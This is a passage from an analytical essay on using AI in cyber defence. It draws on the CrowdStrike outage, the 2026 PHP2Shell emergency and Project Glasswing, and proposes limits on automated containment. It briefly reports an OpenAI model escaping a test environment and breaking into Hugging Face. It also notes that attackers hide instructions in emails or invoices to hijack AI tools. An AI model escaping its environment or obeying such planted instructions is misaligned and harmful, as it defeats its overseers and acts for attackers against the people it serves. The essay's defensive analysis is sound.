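Hoffman expected the pressure to use AI against improving attackers to keep growing, and warned that the resulting defences could have serious hidden flaws. A machine-learning detector relies on assumptions about what malicious software looks like. When somebody finds a way to deceive it, engineers have to retrain it rather than patch it like ordinary software, and retraining may open a different weakness. Hoffman borrowed the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems that become good at stopping familiar attacks but can fail badly against a new one. In one demonstration, researchers used a bias they had found in a commercial antivirus product to disguise 84 per cent of 384 malicious files. The maker said it soon fixed the flaw.

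This was a secondary part of Hoffman's paper, which is mainly about governments breaking into each other's networks to learn about such flaws. Those break-ins could escalate a crisis, a scenario Hoffman presents as a speculative worst case.

Five years later, defenders face this pressure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has set out a vision of AI agents that detect and contain break-ins at machine speed, according to Futurescot. But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

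There is less public evidence of attackers defeating AI defences in the way Hoffman feared, and AI defences have succeeded at least once. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. One success is little evidence of how often such agents miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

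### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security tests, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models, bought from illegal resellers.

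Japan has the most detailed public figures. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to a national commission within three to five days of discovering them.

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

*Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says that many of these breaches are "thought" to involve AI, so the figures don't show how many did. A single break-in at a cloud provider can also lead many customers to file reports. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose fivefold within a month, which is too large an increase to dismiss even if AI's share of it is unknown.

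American agencies have published warnings but few numbers. On 1 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, but it would not say how many federal agencies they had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Four days later the FBI warned of campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Both agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so the term is not a claim about how capable the attackers' models are.

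### Is AI defence compelled?

The NCSC also wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Such practice includes installing updates promptly, taking unneeded systems off the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and dividing a network so that an intruder cannot cross it.

If the NCSC is right, the case for AI defence usually fails on its third premise, that nothing else will cover the gap in time. Suppose the hospital faces 20 serious attacks a year and ordinary practice would stop 19. The AI tool could then stop at most one more, and the hospital's managers would have to weigh that against 18 mistaken disconnections.

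Many organisations do not follow good practice. A hospital may own medical scanners that run on software nobody updates any more, and it can't replace them this week. It may be able to separate them from the rest of the network in a few days, but until then they remain vulnerable to attack, even if years of neglect caused the problem.

The NCSC's reassurance may also soon be out of date. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By then, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The NCSC still advised defenders to expose less to the internet and install updates, but it now said to install them within hours.

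The speed of attacks is a better reason to automate defense than their novelty. Zorz points out that an intrusion can now go from first access to stolen data in minutes, which is too fast for a response that depends entirely on people. Roth adds that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline "can still take an hour".

However, a defence can be automatic without using AI. Current attack frameworks generate conspicuous activity, so a fixed rule that suspends any account making hundreds of unusual requests a minute would catch many of them. Engineers can read and test such a rule in an afternoon. If attackers learn to make their activity less conspicuous, as the NCSC warns they may, fixed rules will miss more attacks and the case for AI detection will strengthen. For now, many organisations have to automate a few responses, but they rarely have to let an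 AI model choose them.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 shows how much harm a fast defence can do without any attacker. Its Falcon software watches for signs of a break-in from inside the core of the Windows operating system. CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, gives the sequence:

- *28 February*: a new version of Falcon introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.
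- *March and April*: CrowdStrike sent out four sets of these rules. They caused no trouble because none of them checked the 21st field.
- *19 July, 04:09 UTC*: CrowdStrike sent out two more sets, one of which did check it. Computers looked for a value that was not there and crashed.
- *05:27 UTC*: CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed in those 78 minutes. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. After about ten days, 99 per cent of the affected software was back online.

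CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its program. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new threats quickly and it treated them as data rather than as a program that could fail. An error in the automatic checker led it to approve the faulty file. CrowdStrike described this update as part of regular operations, intended to gather information on possible new attack techniques, which is a weak reason to skip a trial on a few machines.

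The choice is harder when an update is more urgent. Suppose an attack is breaking into 100 machines an hour, the update would stop it, and each break-in does as much harm as 100 crashes. Sending the update to 1 per cent of machines first, then waiting an hour before sending it to the rest, would do as much harm as about 10,000 crashes. If the update were as bad as the one in July, the wait would prevent about 8.4 million crashes, so waiting would be worthwhile if more than one update in 840 were that bad. The actual rate for CrowdStrike was probably lower, since it sends such updates often. But a ten-minute wait would be worthwhile if more than about one update in 5,000 were that bad, and ten minutes is long enough to notice that machines are crashing.

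CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages, starting with a small group, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also added the missing check to the program. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It has also been developing a way for security software to run outside the core of Windows, so that a crash does less damage.

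### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). An attacker could use the flaws to take control of a web server without logging in. That October, the owners of millions of websites had to decide whether to wait for an update or take their sites offline.

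The PHP developers and several security firms planned to keep the details of PHP2Shell secret until Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) recounts that the details came out in several places on 20 October and that PHP brought the release forward by a day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, which shows that secrecy had already partly failed before the details came out.

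On the evening of 20 October, a website's owner could leave it running, try an unofficial workaround or take it offline until the update arrived at 14:00 UTC the next day. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected the contradictory advice, which included proposed workarounds and a PHP developer's statement that only the update would help. Daubois thought the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about most details. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, an episode that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) revisits.

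Network defenders can decline by limiting access, an option the base commander lacks because the base can't disappear for a night. If an online shop earns £2,000 an hour, closing for 18 hours costs £36,000. If a break-in would cost £900,000, closing makes sense when the chance of one during those hours is above 4 per cent. Nobody could estimate that chance well on 20 October. A museum could lose little by closing its site as a precaution, whereas a hospital might harm patients who use its site to report symptoms. Some organisations can close part of a site, for example by letting people read pages but not send anything in.

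Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out, but by 26 October attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, and there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). That could mean the danger was smaller than people feared, or that closing and updating sites worked. Comparing break-ins at sites that closed with those at similar sites that stayed open would help settle the question.

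Better records would have shortened many closures. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed properly. An organisation with 50 web servers and an accurate list of them could update one, check for ten minutes that its pages still load, and then update the rest.

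### Early access for defenders

Defenders want to use AI to find flaws like PHP's before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

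Access has widened since then. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic offered the public a version with strong cybersecurity safeguards and let security organisations apply for a less restricted one. OpenAI's scheme also admits individual defenders who verify their identity. A large software company can use such access well, but the hospital probably has no staff who could, so it benefits mainly when its suppliers fix their products.

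Fixes for software flaws have fallen far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been sent to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

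A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it. Then every user has to install it. Much essential software depends on a few people, many of them volunteers. Even a known flaw can go unfixed for a long time. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

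Suppose defenders have six months before attackers get an equally good model. They find 5,000 flaws, but maintainers can fix only 200 a month, so 1,200 are fixed by the end and 3,800 are known but still open. Doubling the maintainers' speed would fix another 1,200. Finding twice as many flaws would add little, unless it helped maintainers identify the most dangerous ones, and it would lengthen the list of unfixed flaws, which attackers would want to steal. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which looks like the wrong balance if repair is the bottleneck.

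The NCSC expects many fixes to arrive at once, which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls a "patch wave" (quoted by The Record). Organisations will then have to install more updates with less time to test each one, which will make another failure like CrowdStrike's more likely unless they keep rolling out updates in stages.

### Which actions can be automatic

In its 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI recommends that organisations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, and have staff review the action afterwards. That is sensible for actions that are easy to undo. For the hospital, the division might look like this:

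| Action | What it takes to undo a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Save extra records of suspicious activity | Nothing | Software |
| Make a member of staff log in again | A minute of that person's time | Software |
| Disconnect one office laptop | A few minutes | Software, with review afterwards |
| Block an outside internet address | Removing the block, once somebody notices | Software, if the block expires within an hour |
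| Update all machines | Possibly days of repairs by hand | Software for a small group, then a person |
| Disconnect the pharmacy's server | An hour or more, with medicines delayed | A named person on duty |
| Disconnect patient monitors | Reconnecting is quick, but harm to a patient may be permanent | A person who has checked with the ward |
| Erase files or machines | Perhaps impossible | Two people, after checking the backups |

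The hospital therefore has to consider both how long an action takes to undo and what happens to patients in the meantime. Revoking a staff password is usually harmless, but it may stop the pharmacy if a dispensing machine uses the same account. The FBI also advises checking suspicious IP addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may since have reassigned an address to a harmless customer.

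An easy repair can become a disaster when many machines need it. Fixing one machine after the CrowdStrike failure might take 15 minutes, but at that rate 8.5 million machines need more than two million hours of work. The hospital could limit its tool to disconnecting 20 office machines an hour and have the tool call a person if more need to be disconnected. An attacker might use up that limit with decoys and then spread freely, so the person on call has to be able to raise it quickly.

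An AI tool that reads outside material needs tighter limits because attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice that trick the tool into acting for them. The FBI wants a person to approve before such tools make payments or change records or system settings. This requirement conflicts with automatic isolation if the same tool reads the suspicious email and controls the network. The hospital could separate the two jobs by letting the AI raise an alarm and having a simple program, which never reads the email, carry out only the actions on a short approved list.

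The slower decisions do not have to take an hour either. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". The hospital's managers could agree in advance that the night technician may disconnect the pharmacy after one call to the duty pharmacist. They could test the disconnection on a quiet Sunday morning, with paper prescriptions ready, and time how long the pharmacy takes to recover.
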